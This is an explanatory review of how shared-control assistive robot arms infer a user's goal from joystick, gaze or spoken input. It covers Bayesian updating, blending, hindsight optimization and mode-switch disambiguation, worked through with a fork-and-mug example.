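# How shared-control robots find out what a user wants and show what they have understood

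## Shared control when the robot does not know the goal

In shared autonomy, a user and the robot's software control the robot together. The user steers with a joystick or a simpler device, the software estimates what the user is trying to do, and the robot's movement combines the user's input with assistance based on that estimate. Much of the research concerns robot arms for people who have lost the use of their arms.

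At first, the robot does not know the user's goal, which is what the user wants done now, usually one object or place from a list of candidates. Some systems let users announce the goal by voice or on a touchscreen. In *Recursive Bayesian Human Intent Recognition in Shared-Control Robotics*, Jain and Argall argue against requiring this, because announcements can add to the mental load of someone who is already busy steering. The usual alternative is to infer the goal from the user's steering, but steering often gives little evidence of the goal. Two methods address ambiguous cases. In active disambiguation, the robot acts so that the user's later inputs better distinguish the possible goals. Legible motion lets an observer who does not know the goal infer it quickly and confidently.

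### The arms and the devices that steer them

Assistive arms are typically mounted on power wheelchairs. Their users include people with tetraplegia, a loss of movement or feeling in all four limbs after a spinal cord injury in the neck, and people with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a disease that progressively paralyses the muscles. Fosbrooke, Christen and colleagues (2026), in *Assistive Robotic Arm to Support Activities of Daily Living*, count three models that have reached the market and describe adoption as limited, partly because of high prices and complicated controls. People who get an arm seem to use it. Spittel, Meyer and colleagues (2024), in *User expectations and experiences of an assistive robotic arm*, surveyed 14 people with ALS in Germany who had a JACO, an arm made by the Canadian firm Kinova. Ten used it daily and the other four several times a week, mostly to handle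 objects, drink, press buttons, and scratch or put on glasses. The sample is small and probably favourable, because only 32 of the 85 patients who entered the study received an arm, and fewer than half of those answered the follow-up.

The controls are complicated because the robot has more movements than the joystick has signals. A robot hand can move along three directions in space, turn about three axes, and open and close, which makes seven movements. The joystick that comes with the JACO gives only three signals, by tilting forward and back, tilting left and right, and twisting. The user therefore has to work in control modes. A control mode is the subset of the robot's movements that a limited input device can command at one time. Herlant, Holladay and Srinivasa describe the standard arrangement in *Assistive Teleoperation of Robot Arms via Automatic Time-Optimal Mode Switching*. One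 mode moves the hand through space, another turns the wrist, and a third works the fingers, and the user switches between them with buttons on the stick.

The fewer signals a device has, the more modes it needs. In *Active Intent Disambiguation for Shared Control Robots* (Gopinath and Argall, 2020), a two-axis joystick needed five modes and a head array, which is a set of switches in a headrest, needed seven. Here the rear switch of the head array cycles through the modes, and the left and right switches move the robot's hand in opposite directions along a single dimension. A sip-and-puff device is a straw that registers hard and soft sips and hard and soft puffs. The user has to both move the robot and change modes with those four signals. *Customized Handling of Unintended Interface Operation in Assistive Robots* (2020) reports that this makes unintended commands quite likely, and that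 fatigue and saliva in the straw make the problem worse.

Users often cannot pick a better device. *Characterization of Assistive Robot Arm Teleoperation* (Nejati Javaremi and Argall, 2020) included eight participants with spinal cord injuries. One had no arm movement and could not use the joystick, and another wore a neck brace and could not use the head array. *Independence in the Home* (2023) follows Henry, a non-speaking man with quadriplegia, who steers a mobile robot by moving his head. He switches between driving, arm and wrist modes with single, double, triple and long clicks of a mouse button.

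All this switching slows users down. Herlant and colleagues had six able-bodied people dial a telephone, pour water and unscrew a jar with a Kinova arm, and found that they spent 17.4% of their working time changing modes. The participants did not get noticeably faster at switching over half an hour, though they switched more than a hundred times on average. Three people who used a JACO at home every day told the same researchers that simple tasks such as eating took too many movements, and that they often gave up and left them to a caregiver. Some users avoid the awkward modes altogether. In *Evaluation of a Vision-Guided Shared-Control Robotic Arm System with Power Wheelchair Users* (Kane Styler, Deng and colleagues, 2025), several of the twelve participants tried to swing open a cabinet door without ever entering wrist mode. The door often bounced back, and manual attempts succeeded only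 39% of the time.

Modes also limit what the robot can learn from the user. A user who wants to move diagonally can express only one component of that direction at a time, and the robot receives no input during the pauses between components.

### A hand, a fork and a mug

For example, a robot hand rests at (0,0) on a table, with a fork at (-1,4) and a mug at (1,4), where the first coordinate is the left-right position and the second is the distance forward. Both objects are about 4.1 units from the hand, the fork 14 degrees to the left of straight ahead and the mug 14 degrees to the right.

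The user has two control modes. In forward-back mode the user can press "forward" or "back", and in left-right mode "left" or "right". Herlant and colleagues used almost the same set-up in an online experiment, where people guided a dot to a target with two arrow keys and pressed the space bar to switch the keys between vertical and horizontal movement. The target in that experiment was plainly visible, whereas here the robot has to work out which of two objects is the target.

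Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell (2015), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization*, wrote this problem down as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. In an ordinary Markov decision process an agent sees the state of the world, chooses an action and pays some cost, and the next state depends only on the present state and the action. "Partially observable" means that the agent cannot see all of the state and must work from indirect evidence. In shared autonomy the pieces are these:

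- The state is a pair $s=(x,g)$. The robot's own configuration $x$, here the position of the hand, is known. The user's goal $g$, fork or mug, is hidden.
- The action $a$ is the robot's movement. It changes $x$ and leaves $g$ alone. (Jain and Argall also allow a small chance that the user switches goals at any step.)
- The observations are the user's inputs $u$. They are the only evidence about $g$.
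- The cost depends on the state, the action and also the user's input, which is unusual for a POMDP. Javdani and colleagues included the input so that they could penalize the robot for departing from what the user commanded.

Ideally, the robot would choose the actions with the lowest expected total cost, accounting for what it might still learn from later inputs. Computing that policy exactly is generally intractable, so Javdani and colleagues used hindsight optimization, which chooses assistance as if the goal will be known at the next step. With any approximation, the robot still needs to assign probabilities to the candidate goals, which are called its belief, and it needs a rule for revising them.

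### From an input to a belief

The rule is Bayes' rule:

$$b_{t+1}(g)=\frac{P(u_t\mid x_t,g)\;b_t(g)}{\sum_{g'}P(u_t\mid x_t,g')\;b_t(g')}$$

Here $b_t(g)$ is the probability of goal $g$ before the user gives input $u_t$ at time $t$, and $b_{t+1}(g)$ is the probability after it. The position of the hand when the user gives the input is $x_t$. The term $P(u_t\mid x_t,g)$ is the probability that a user with goal $g$ would give that input from that position. The sum in the denominator runs over every candidate goal $g'$ and makes the new probabilities add up to one.

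Everything therefore rests on $P(u\mid x,g)$, the user model: the robot's assumption about how likely each input is from a user with a given goal. The common choice treats users as noisily rational (the literature also says "Boltzmann-rational"). They tend to give inputs that serve their goal, and they make mistakes, more often when the mistake costs little:

$$P(u\mid x,g)=\frac{\exp\big(\beta\,R(u,x,g)\big)}{\sum_{u'}\exp\big(\beta\,R(u',x,g)\big)}$$

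$R(u,x,g)$ scores how well input $u$ serves goal $g$ from position $x$, and $u'$ ranges over the inputs the user could have given. In *Legible Shared Autonomy*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) score an input by how much closer it brings the robot to the goal, minus a penalty for effort. The parameter $\beta$ sets how reliably the user chooses good inputs. At $\beta=0$, every input is equally likely whatever the goal, and as $\beta$ grows, the user comes closer to always giving the best one. Jain and Argall fitted $\beta$ to data from a pilot experiment, which seems wiser than guessing because impairments and awkward devices both make people look less rational than they are.

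Now suppose the user is in left-right mode, where each input moves the hand one unit. "Left" takes the hand to (-1,0), which is 4 units from the fork, and "right" takes it to (1,0), which is about 4.47 units away. Both inputs take the same effort, so "left" is better by 0.47 for someone who wants the fork. With $\beta$ at about 4.65, the formula gives a 90% chance that a fork user presses "left" and a 10% chance that they press "right". By symmetry, a mug user presses "left" 10% of the time.

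Suppose the robot starts at 50/50 and the user presses "left". Then

$$b(\text{fork})=\frac{0.9\times0.5}{0.9\times0.5+0.1\times0.5}=\frac{0.45}{0.50}=0.9$$

That one press raised the robot's belief that the user wants the fork from 50% to 90%. If the user had been in forward-back mode and pressed "forward", the belief would have stayed at 50%. That step shortens the distance to both objects equally, so fork users and mug users are equally likely to make it. If that probability is $p$, the new belief is $0.5p/(0.5p+0.5p)$, which is 0.5 for any $p$, however reliable the user is. An input changes the belief only to the extent that people with different goals would give it at different rates.

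The figure of 0.9 is only as accurate as the user model used to compute it. If this user hits the wrong switch a quarter of the time, as could easily happen with a sip-and-puff device late in the day, the correct belief after "left" is 0.75, and a robot that computes 0.9 is overconfident.

Some earlier methods infer the goal from where the hand started and where it is now, ignoring the inputs in between. This is harmless while the user does all the steering, but once the robot helps, it causes some of the hand's movement itself. If the robot moves the hand towards the fork because the fork seems likely to be the goal, that movement raises the fork's estimated probability further. Javdani and colleagues point out this feedback and avoid it by updating the probabilities only from the user's inputs.

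Gopinath and Argall compared several inference rules in 500 simulated trials with three to five goals and random gaps in the input. Step-by-step Bayesian updating ranked the right goal first 87.43% of the time. Their own rule, which lets the belief drift back to even odds when no input arrives, did almost no better, at 87.46%. A rule based on the path so far reached 59.15%. Real accuracy may well be lower, because the simulated users headed straight for their goals with some noise, as the models assume. No rule can distinguish between goals if the inputs contain no information that separates them.

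### Turning a belief into help

The simplest way to act on a belief is blending: adding the user's command and the robot's command in proportions that set who has more authority. Dragan and Srinivasa (2012), in *Assistive Teleoperation*, observed that many apparently different kinds of assistance fit this pattern, and Belsare, Karimi and colleagues (2026), in *What Is My Robot Thinking?*, still describe it as the typical approach. The formula is

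$$u=(1-\alpha)\,u_h+\alpha\,u_r$$

where $u_h$ is the user's command, $u_r$ is the command the robot would choose to reach the most probable goal, and $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the robot's share of the control.

The share should depend on how sure the robot is, because, as Jain and Argall note, help towards the wrong goal can be worse than no help. Designers therefore usually build in a confidence threshold. In Gopinath and Argall's version, with $b$ for the probability of the leading goal,

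$$\alpha=\begin{cases}0 & b\le\rho_1\\[2pt] \rho_3\,\dfrac{b-\rho_1}{\rho_2-\rho_1} & \rho_1<b\le\rho_2\\[2pt] \rho_3 & b>\rho_2\end{cases}$$

When the robot's belief in a goal is below $\rho_1$, the user steers alone. Between $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$, the robot's share of control rises linearly, and above $\rho_2$ it stays at its maximum, $\rho_3$. Gopinath and Argall scaled the thresholds to the number of candidate goals. With two objects, the robot starts helping at a belief of 0.6 and reaches its maximum share of 70% at 0.7.

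When the belief is 50/50, the hand does exactly what the user commands. After one "left", the belief is 0.9 and $\alpha$ is 0.7. If the user keeps pushing left at full speed, the command $u_h$ is (-1, 0). The robot's command points from the starting position toward the fork and is about (-0.24, 0.97). The blend is (-0.47, 0.68), so the hand moves forward and to the left, although the user is still in left-right mode and cannot command forward movement. Blending is most useful in cases like this, where the robot supplies the movement that the current mode leaves out.

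The choice of thresholds is a judgment call, and published systems differ widely. Jain and Argall measured confidence as the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely goals. Their robot started helping at a gap of 30 percentage points and reached the same 70% ceiling at 90, which with two objects means beliefs of 0.65 and 0.95. After that first "left", it would still be giving less than its maximum help. Dragan and Srinivasa call the ends of this range timid and aggressive assistance. Their users preferred aggressive help on tasks that were very hard to do by hand and timid help when the robot had the goal wrong. On easy tasks, opinions were mixed.

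Recent work still increases assistance as the robot becomes more certain of the goal, but refines how the level is set. *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* (2026) includes an analysis in which the best level of assistance falls as uncertainty about the goal rises, and increases where the surroundings constrain movement more tightly. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (2026) uses the entropy of the whole belief (how spread out the probabilities are) instead of the probability of the most likely goal, and takes evidence from the operator's gaze as well as the arm's motion.

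### What the robot cannot read, and what the user cannot

Blending withholds help when the goal is unclear, and in a case like the fork and the mug, the goal can stay unclear for most of the task. Suppose the user wants the mug and starts in forward-back mode, which is reasonable because most of the distance lies that way. They press "forward" until the hand reaches (0,4), level with both objects. A user who wanted the fork would have been equally likely to give each of those inputs, so the robot's belief stays at 50/50 and it doesn't help. The robot gets evidence of the goal only when the user switches modes and presses "right", after covering four of the five units of travel without help. Nothing in the blending rule prompts the robot to act when the user is in a mode whose inputs can't distinguish the goals.

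The second gap is that the user cannot see what the robot believes. Liu and colleagues give the example of a user reaching for a tissue with a cup nearby. The robot has correctly inferred that the user wants the tissue and moves efficiently towards it, but the same movement would also suit the cup. The user cannot tell that the robot has understood, and keeps steering unnecessarily. When the robot has inferred the wrong object, the same ambiguity keeps the user from noticing until the arm is clearly off course, and the correction is then larger. On the table with the fork and the mug, a robot that wrongly favours the fork and heads straight for it has drifted only a quarter of a unit to the left after a full unit of travel, so its movement still looks much like progress towards the mug.

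Belsare and colleagues gave 25 participants assistance that used the same inference and blending rules, with and without an on-screen or spoken indication of the inferred goal. With the indication, the robot's inferred goal matched the user's better and users made fewer corrections.

The two gaps are linked. Dragan and Srinivasa's *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) lists the closed loop between prediction and user behaviour among the challenges for a robot that shares control. A user who is unsure what the robot is doing may push the stick to check, or to resist a movement they do not understand, and the standard user model treats that push as more evidence of whether the user wants the fork or the mug.

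## Waiting for evidence or seeking it

A robot that cannot tell whether the user wants the fork or the mug can respond in three ways. In passive inference, it keeps assisting and updates its belief from whatever the user presses. In explicit asking, it asks the user, aloud or on a screen, and uses the answer. In active disambiguation, it acts to resolve the uncertainty, for instance by moving the hand or switching the control mode. Asking gives the user an extra task. Active disambiguation avoids this but may put the hand or the joystick in a state the user would not have chosen.

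While the user who wants the mug keeps pressing "forward", a passive robot learns nothing about the goal, because that press fits the fork equally well. A robot that asks questions would say "Fork or mug?" A robot that uses active disambiguation could switch the joystick to left-right mode, where the next press will be evidence for one object over the other.

Javdani and colleagues brought hindsight optimization to shared autonomy in 2015. They knew that the method gives the robot no reason to look for evidence of what the user wants, but argued that in shared autonomy it seldom needs to. Parts of that argument hold up well.

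### How hindsight optimization chooses a movement

The robot repeats three steps:

1. For each candidate goal $g$, it supposes that $g$ is what the user wants and works out $Q_g(x,u,a)$. This is the cost of making movement $a$ now, from position $x$ and after user input $u$, and then doing whatever is best for $g$ until the task is over.
2. It averages these costs over the goals, weighting each by its current belief $b(g)$.
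3. It makes the movement with the lowest average, reads the user's next input and updates the belief.

The average is

$$Q(b,u,a)=\sum_g b(g)\,Q_g(x,u,a)$$

In a simple version, the robot minimizes the expected distance left to travel, and the hand moves one unit at a time. At (0,0) the belief is 50/50 and both objects are 4.12 units away. A step forward leaves the hand 3.16 units from each. A step left leaves it 4 units from the fork and 4.47 from the mug, an average of 4.24, which is worse than staying put. So the robot moves forward, although its belief favors neither object. Blending would give no help here. At (0,4) both objects are one unit away. A step left reaches the fork but leaves the mug two units away, so the average stays at one unit. No step lowers it, so the robot waits for the user.

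Javdani, Admoni and colleagues (2017), in *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming*, set out what the approximation gives up. Write $\pi$ for a policy, a rule that picks the robot's movements from the inputs so far, and $V_g^{\pi}(x)$ for the total cost of following it when the goal is $g$. The exact solution and the approximation are

$$V^*(b)=\min_{\pi}\,\mathbb{E}_{g\sim b}\big[V_g^{\pi}(x)\big],\qquad V^{\mathrm{HS}}(b)=\mathbb{E}_{g\sim b}\Big[\min_{\pi}V_g^{\pi}(x)\Big]$$

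In the exact version, the robot must choose one policy before it knows the goal. A movement that prompts revealing inputs can be worthwhile, because the policy can use those inputs later. In the approximation, the minimum is inside the average, so each goal gets its own best policy, as if the robot were certain to learn the goal after the present step, whatever it does now. This makes $V^{\mathrm{HS}}$ an optimistic estimate, never higher than $V^*$. It also means that a movement made only to gather evidence adds cost without any benefit.

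### What evidence is worth

Suppose a wrong choice between the fork and the mug wastes 10 seconds, because the robot has to back out and start again. A robot that commits at 50/50 loses 5 seconds on average. If it first spends 1 second on a probe, either a movement or a question, and is then 90% accurate, it still has a 10% chance of losing 10 seconds. Including the probe, it loses 2 seconds on average, which is 3 fewer than if it had committed immediately.

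Hindsight optimization gives a different answer because it assumes the goal will be known after the next step, whatever the robot does. It therefore counts the probe as adding 1 second and waiting as adding none. It would reject the probe if it added any time at all.

Sometimes that is right. If the same evidence arrives unprompted and without delay, waiting loses only the 1 second lost to the remaining errors, so the probe would be a waste. If the evidence takes $d$ seconds to arrive and the robot can do nothing useful meanwhile, waiting loses $1+d$ seconds, and the probe is better once $d$ exceeds 1. If the robot can move towards both objects while it waits, the delay loses less time, and the probe has to be better to be worth using. Much of the dispute over waiting and seeking is therefore about how long users take to reveal their goals.

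Evidence must also be able to change the robot's choice. Suppose the robot is already 95% sure that the user wants the fork, and the probe is right 90% of the time. If the probe points to the mug, the robot's belief in the fork falls to 68%, and it should still reach for the fork. On average, the probe would reduce the robot's uncertainty by about 0.12 bits, so a robot that scores probes only in bits would count it as useful even though it saves no time.

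### The case for waiting

Javdani and colleagues rest their case on three premises:

- Users give input all the time, so evidence arrives without any effort by the robot. It also arrives when it matters. If the best movement is the same for several goals, the robot can make it without knowing which one is right, and if the best movements differ, the user's inputs should differ too.
- Users would dislike a robot that went looking for evidence. It might work against their steering to reach a place where their inputs differ most between goals, and it would treat them as an oracle to consult.
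- The computation stays cheap. With a simple distance-based cost, and on the assumption that the robot will finish the task alone, their system could recompute its assistance 50 times a second, fast enough to feel responsive.

Two teleoperation studies compared hindsight optimization with a version of blending that helped only once the hand was within a set distance of a target. In the grasping study, ten people with experience in robotics used two joysticks to pick up a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. Hindsight optimization was faster (p = 0.006) and required less joystick input (p = 0.021). The participants noticed that it was faster but tended to prefer blending, with an average score of 2.9 on a scale from 1 (prefer blending) to 7 (prefer hindsight optimization). With so few people, the difference from neutral was not statistically significant. They felt more in control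 with blending, and one disliked the feeling that hindsight optimization "has a mind of its own".

The feeding study was larger and closer to real use. Twenty-three able-bodied people used a Kinova arm with a two-axis joystick and three control modes to place a fork above one of three bites of food. Each had five trials with direct control, blending, hindsight optimization and full autonomy. The analysis covers 22 of them. With hindsight optimization, people succeeded more often than with blending or direct control, took less time, and switched modes and moved the joystick less. Eight of the 22 never changed mode while using it. This time people also liked it better than blending and ranked it higher, although they again felt less in control. Full autonomy was faster still, but the robot chose the bite, and one participant complained that it had ignored the marshmallow they wanted.

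Javdani and colleagues think the order of steps in each task explains much of the change in preference. In the feeding task, users first had to rotate the fork to point down, which meant cycling through modes. All three bites needed that rotation, so a robot could do it without knowing which bite the user wanted. Blending gave no help for the first 29.4 seconds on average, longer than the 18.5 seconds that a typical trial with hindsight optimization took in total. The grasping task needed little rotation, and blending started in time to help with it.

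These results support helping with several goals at once. Neither study included a robot that sought evidence, so the results don't count against seeking it.

### Where the premises weaken

The assumption of constant input suits a joystick user who is doing nothing else. It suits someone using a sip-and-puff straw much less, or someone talking to a visitor while the arm moves. Such a user may give no input for many seconds, and at (0,4) hindsight optimization will wait until they do. The method can also reduce the input it relies on. In the feeding study, many participants barely steered until the robot had brought the fork near all the bites. In the grasping study, one participant who liked the method never pushed the stick along one axis in any of three trials, because the robot was already moving the right way. This did no harm with a joystick, because users provided the evidence when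 they took over at the end, but the delay is a problem for users of slower devices.

The claim that evidence arrives when it matters has a mathematical defence. Aronson and Admoni (2022), in *Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation*, proved a version of it for noisily rational users. In the simplest case there are two goals and two inputs, and helping the wrong way costs $R$. With the reliability parameter $\beta$ set to 1, the user gives the wrong input with probability $1/(1+e^R)$, so a robot that follows the input expects to lose

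$$\frac{R}{1+e^{R}}$$

The expected loss is 0.27 for $R=1$ and only 0.03 for $R=5$. As mistakes become more serious, the user's chance of making one shrinks faster than the loss from it grows. The paper's general result is that the expected loss goes to zero as the right movement becomes more important.

The proof assumes that users can command any movement the robot can make, but control modes prevent this. Someone who wants the mug and presses "forward" in forward-back mode has made no error. Aronson and Admoni stress that the interface has removed the evidence. The hand then travels 5 units through (0,4) instead of 4.12 in a straight line.

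Active disambiguation has less to gain over hindsight optimization than over blending, at least where the goals share most of the route. Blending leaves the user to do the first four units unaided, while hindsight optimization does them even though the two goals are still equally likely. If the goals call for different movements from the start, as with two cups whose handles face different ways, the robot soon has no way to help that suits every goal.

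The premise about frustration has little support. One of the two works that Javdani and colleagues cite for it is about interactive machine learning, not robot arms. The premise also applies better to repeated questions than to a small sideways movement that makes the next press more informative. Such a movement may well annoy people, but the passive method annoyed people too. One participant in the grasping study said it "did things that I was not expecting".

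The computation needed to solve the whole POMDP is a real obstacle, but a robot can look one input ahead with very little. With two goals and four possible presses, it calculates eight likelihoods for each movement it considers. Brooks and Szafir's balanced system, for example, weighs progress towards the goals against getting better evidence.

### Gaze as a second source

People usually look at an object before they reach for it, so their gaze might reveal the goal while their commands still fit either object. Aronson and Admoni tested this with 12 people, who controlled a robot arm in a laboratory from home over live video to grasp one of two cups. The hand started midway between the cups, and their handles faced different ways, so each cup required a different sideways movement and wrist roll. People tended to start with the forward movement and tilt that both cups required, so the robot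 could not infer their choice from these first movements.

The robot used hindsight optimization in every condition, but its estimate of the user's goal came from joystick input, natural gaze, or both. Each participant completed four trials per condition. In 21 of the 47 trials with both sources (45%), gaze indicated a goal within about the first 20 seconds. In 9 it did so later, and in 17 it never did. The early-gaze trials were shorter than joystick-only trials and took less steering, and the robot began its sideways assistance sooner. Overall, though, the combined condition was no better than the joystick alone. Early gaze was also not randomly assigned, and users who glance at a cup early may decide faster anyway.

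Gaze without joystick input was a poor guide to the user's goal. In 35% of trials the user never fixated on either cup. A stray glance was worse, because it sent the robot towards the wrong cup. The user then watched the hand and that cup to avoid a collision, and the robot took this as further evidence that the user wanted that cup. One participant compared the experience to holding "a slimy eel", and some gave up and changed their goal to suit the robot.

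Users may also stop looking naturally. Eight of the 12 participants did not notice that the robot was responding to their eyes. In *ASHA* (2022), where users guided an arm to a bottle by looking, five users reported exaggerating their gaze to correct the robot. Gaze used this way is a command, and a model of ordinary looking no longer fits it. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) treats gaze as a command from the start and has users look deliberately at the object they want, which is closer to picking from a menu than to passive inference.

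### Handing over at the fork in the road

A robot can also respond to ambiguity by giving the user more control. The method in *Adaptive Human-Robot Policy Blending for Shared Control Teleoperation* (Oh, 2024) does this at decision points, where the best movements for different goals conflict. The robot combines the movements it would make for every candidate goal into one distribution and checks whether that distribution has more than one peak. At (0,0) the directions to the fork and the mug are 28 degrees apart, at (0,3) they are 90 degrees apart, and at (0,4) they are opposite.

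Yielding there has little downside, since no movement would serve both objects, and it keeps the robot from moving the hand the wrong way while the user is deciding. It does not get the robot evidence any sooner, because a user at (0,4) in forward-back mode still has to change modes. Oh tested the learned version with simulated users, so we don't yet know how real people would respond to being handed control at such moments.

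### Asking in words

The simplest probe is a question. Javdani and colleagues object that goals often lie on a continuum, such as where to put an object down or how large a bite to cut, and that nobody can specify these exactly. But a question only has to distinguish between the remaining candidates. *A Survey of Language-Based Communication in Robotics* (2024) reports that robots do better with questions aimed at the particular difficulty, such as "Fork or mug?", than with requests to reword the instruction, such as "Please repeat that."

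Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*, gave a cooking robot explicit rules for when to ask and what to ask. The cost of an interruption, $C_q(t)$, is highest just after a question and falls steadily to a minimum. The robot asks when

$$H(g)>C_q(t)\,\log n$$

where $H(g)$ is the entropy of its belief and $n$ is the number of plausible goals. With two goals at 50/50, the robot asks whenever $C_q$ is below 1. At 90/10 it asks only when $C_q$ is below about 0.47. It then picks the question whose possible answers would leave the least uncertainty on average. To separate oatmeal from a fruit parfait, it might ask whether the dish should be warm or chilled. In simulated and small real-world cooking tasks, the system made fewer mistakes than methods that used only actions or only language.

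The rule compares the cost of asking with all of the robot's uncertainty, not just the part that the best question would remove, so it can trigger a question that hardly helps. It also ignores how serious a mistake would be, because the entropy is the same whether a mistake wastes a second or spills hot soup.

Pathak and Krishna (2026), in *When Should a Failing Robot Ask?*, put the stakes in. They studied a simulated arm that has failed at a task and must either act on its own diagnosis or ask a person what went wrong. The right repair costs 1 unit, a wrong one adds 10, and a question costs 3. The person's answer is correct 80% of the time, useless 15% and wrong 5%. If $p$ is the probability that the robot's own diagnosis is right, the expected costs are

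$$\text{act}=11-10p,\qquad \text{ask}=6-1.5p$$

so the robot should ask when $p$ is below about 0.59. At $p=0.4$, acting costs 7.0 and asking 5.4. At $p=0.8$, acting costs 3.0 and asking 4.8. If a question costs only 1 unit the threshold rises to 0.82, and at 10 units the robot should never ask. Pathak and Krishna credit the principle to Howard's work on the value of information. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) starts from the same principle for language assistants, and values a question by how much its answer improves what follows.

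Pathak and Krishna found that open vision-language models, which take images and text as input, did not follow this rule when choosing whether to ask. A fourfold change in the penalty for a question did not affect how often the models asked, and their stated confidence did not predict whether they were right. Pathak and Krishna conclude that designers should tie the decision to measured accuracy and stated penalties. A script played the human in their experiment, so the penalty of 3 units for a question is an assumption, and it is the number that matters most for a tired user. *PACT* (2026), which tests robots that assist one person over several days, describes two ways a robot can misjudge when to ask. A robot that asks too little acts while still uncertain, and one that asks too much is accurate mainly because it keeps interrupting.

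The same arithmetic shows when the robot should ask a question instead of making a probing movement. Suppose the movement still takes 1 second and gives 90% accuracy, while a spoken question takes 3 seconds and gives 98%. If a mistake wastes 10 seconds, the average total time is 2 seconds with the movement and 3.2 with the question, so the robot should move. If a mistake wastes a minute, the totals are 7 and 4.2 seconds, so it should ask. The totals are equal when a mistake wastes 25 seconds. Questions are also better when steering can't separate the goals. If the mug stood directly behind the fork, users would steer the same way for both until the hand was nearly at the fork, and steering towards a tomato doesn't show whether the user wants it sliced or blended.

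Recent assistive systems use language in several ways. *I See What You Want* (2026) discusses CASPER, which infers the user's intent with a vision-language model and asks the user to confirm it before the robot proceeds. Confirmation takes only a yes or no and guards against confident mistakes, but the robot must still infer the goal passively first. In *Assistron* (2026), users volunteer spoken commands while using the joystick, and the robot combines both as evidence, so it doesn't have to interrupt them. *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning* (2026) is aimed at people with paralysis and asks about lasting preferences, such as how fast the robot should move and how close it should come. These answers stay useful over many tasks, so the robot can ask less often than if it asked about each reach, as with the fork and the mug.

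Answering a question also takes more effort for some people than for others. Someone who speaks easily can say "mug" in a second while still steering by hand. Henry, the non-speaking man who steers with his head and a mouse button, would have to stop driving the arm to reply. For him, even a well-chosen question could take more effort than a robot movement that makes his next steering input more informative.

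## Choosing the control mode that reveals most

A robot can make the user's next press more informative without moving the arm, by changing what the joystick controls. If it switches the user who wants the mug from forward-back to left-right mode at the start, their next press will probably be "right", which would raise the robot's belief that they want the mug from 50% to 90%.

Gopinath and Argall (2017) proposed this kind of active disambiguation in *Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation* and called the idea behind it inverse legibility. With legible motion, a person infers the robot's goal. Inverse legibility reverses these roles, so the robot picks the control mode in which the user's commands are easiest to interpret. Switching modes never moves the robot's hand, which partly addresses the worry that a robot looking for evidence would work against the user's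 steering. But the switch does prevent the user, at least briefly, from making the movement they were about to make.

### How the robot scores a mode

Gopinath and Argall set out the full algorithm in 2020. The robot scores each movement it can make (forward-back, left-right, a turn about one axis and so on) and then adds up the scores within each mode. For a single movement it works as follows:

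1. The robot simulates the user pushing steadily in one direction and updates its belief as if the user had really done so. It records the projected belief at two future moments, one soon and one later.
2. It computes four features of the projected belief and combines them into a score.
3. It does the same for the opposite direction and adds the two scores.

Write $p_i$ for the projected probability of goal $i$ at the earlier moment. The four features are:

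- The maximum, $\Gamma=\max_i p_i$, is the probability of the leading goal.
- The separation, $\Lambda=\sum_{i<j}|p_i-p_j|$, adds up the differences between every pair of goals.
- The lead, $\Omega$, is the probability of the leading goal minus that of the runner-up.
- The gradient spread, $\Upsilon=\sum_{i<j}\left|\frac{\Delta p_i}{\Delta x}-\frac{\Delta p_j}{\Delta x}\right|$, measures how fast the probabilities would keep moving apart if the user carried on. Here $\Delta p_i$ is the change in a goal's probability between the two moments, and $\Delta x$ is the distance the hand travels between them.

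The score for movement $k$ in one direction is

$$D_k^{\pm}=w\,(\Gamma\,\Lambda\,\Omega)+(1-w)\,\Upsilon$$

The weight $w$ balances the short-term product against the long-term gradient, and Gopinath and Argall set it to 0.5. The score for a mode $m$, and the mode the robot chooses, are then

$$D_m=\sum_{k\in m}\big(D_k^{+}+D_k^{-}\big),\qquad m^*=\arg\max_m D_m$$

The table below applies this to the fork and the mug from a belief of 50/50. It takes one press as the earlier moment and two presses as the later one, with the same Bayesian update and user model as before. (Gopinath and Argall project the belief with their own inference rule.)

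| Simulated press | Belief (fork, mug) | $\Gamma$ | $\Lambda$ | $\Omega$ | Product | $\Upsilon$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left | (0.9, 0.1) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.19 |
| Right | (0.1, 0.9) | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 0.19 |
| Forward | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Back | (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each sideways press scores 0.5 × 0.576 + 0.5 × 0.19, or 0.38. Left-right mode therefore scores 0.77 in total and forward-back mode scores 0, so the robot switches the user to left-right mode. Once the user presses "right", the belief passes the blending threshold and the robot starts supplying the forward movement.

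### Where the score goes wrong

The score is a heuristic, as Gopinath and Argall say themselves. Its short-term part measures how confident the robot would become, which is different from how much it would learn. With two goals, $\Lambda$ and $\Omega$ are equal, and the product reduces to

$$b\,(2b-1)^2$$

where $b$ is the probability of the leading goal after the simulated press. Neither the user's true goal nor the robot's starting belief appears in this formula, and both omissions cause trouble.

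Because the score leaves out the user's true goal, a confident mistake scores as well as a confident success. If a user who wants the mug hits "left" by accident, the robot becomes 90% sure of the fork, and the score is the same 0.576. An overconfident user model also inflates the score. For the user who hits the wrong switch a quarter of the time, the correct belief of 0.75 gives a product of 0.19, a third of what the robot computes. If every mode were equally unreliable, this would do little harm, since the ranking of modes might not change. But if a user controls the stick well forwards and back and poorly sideways, a robot that assumes the same reliability in every mode would overrate left-right mode.

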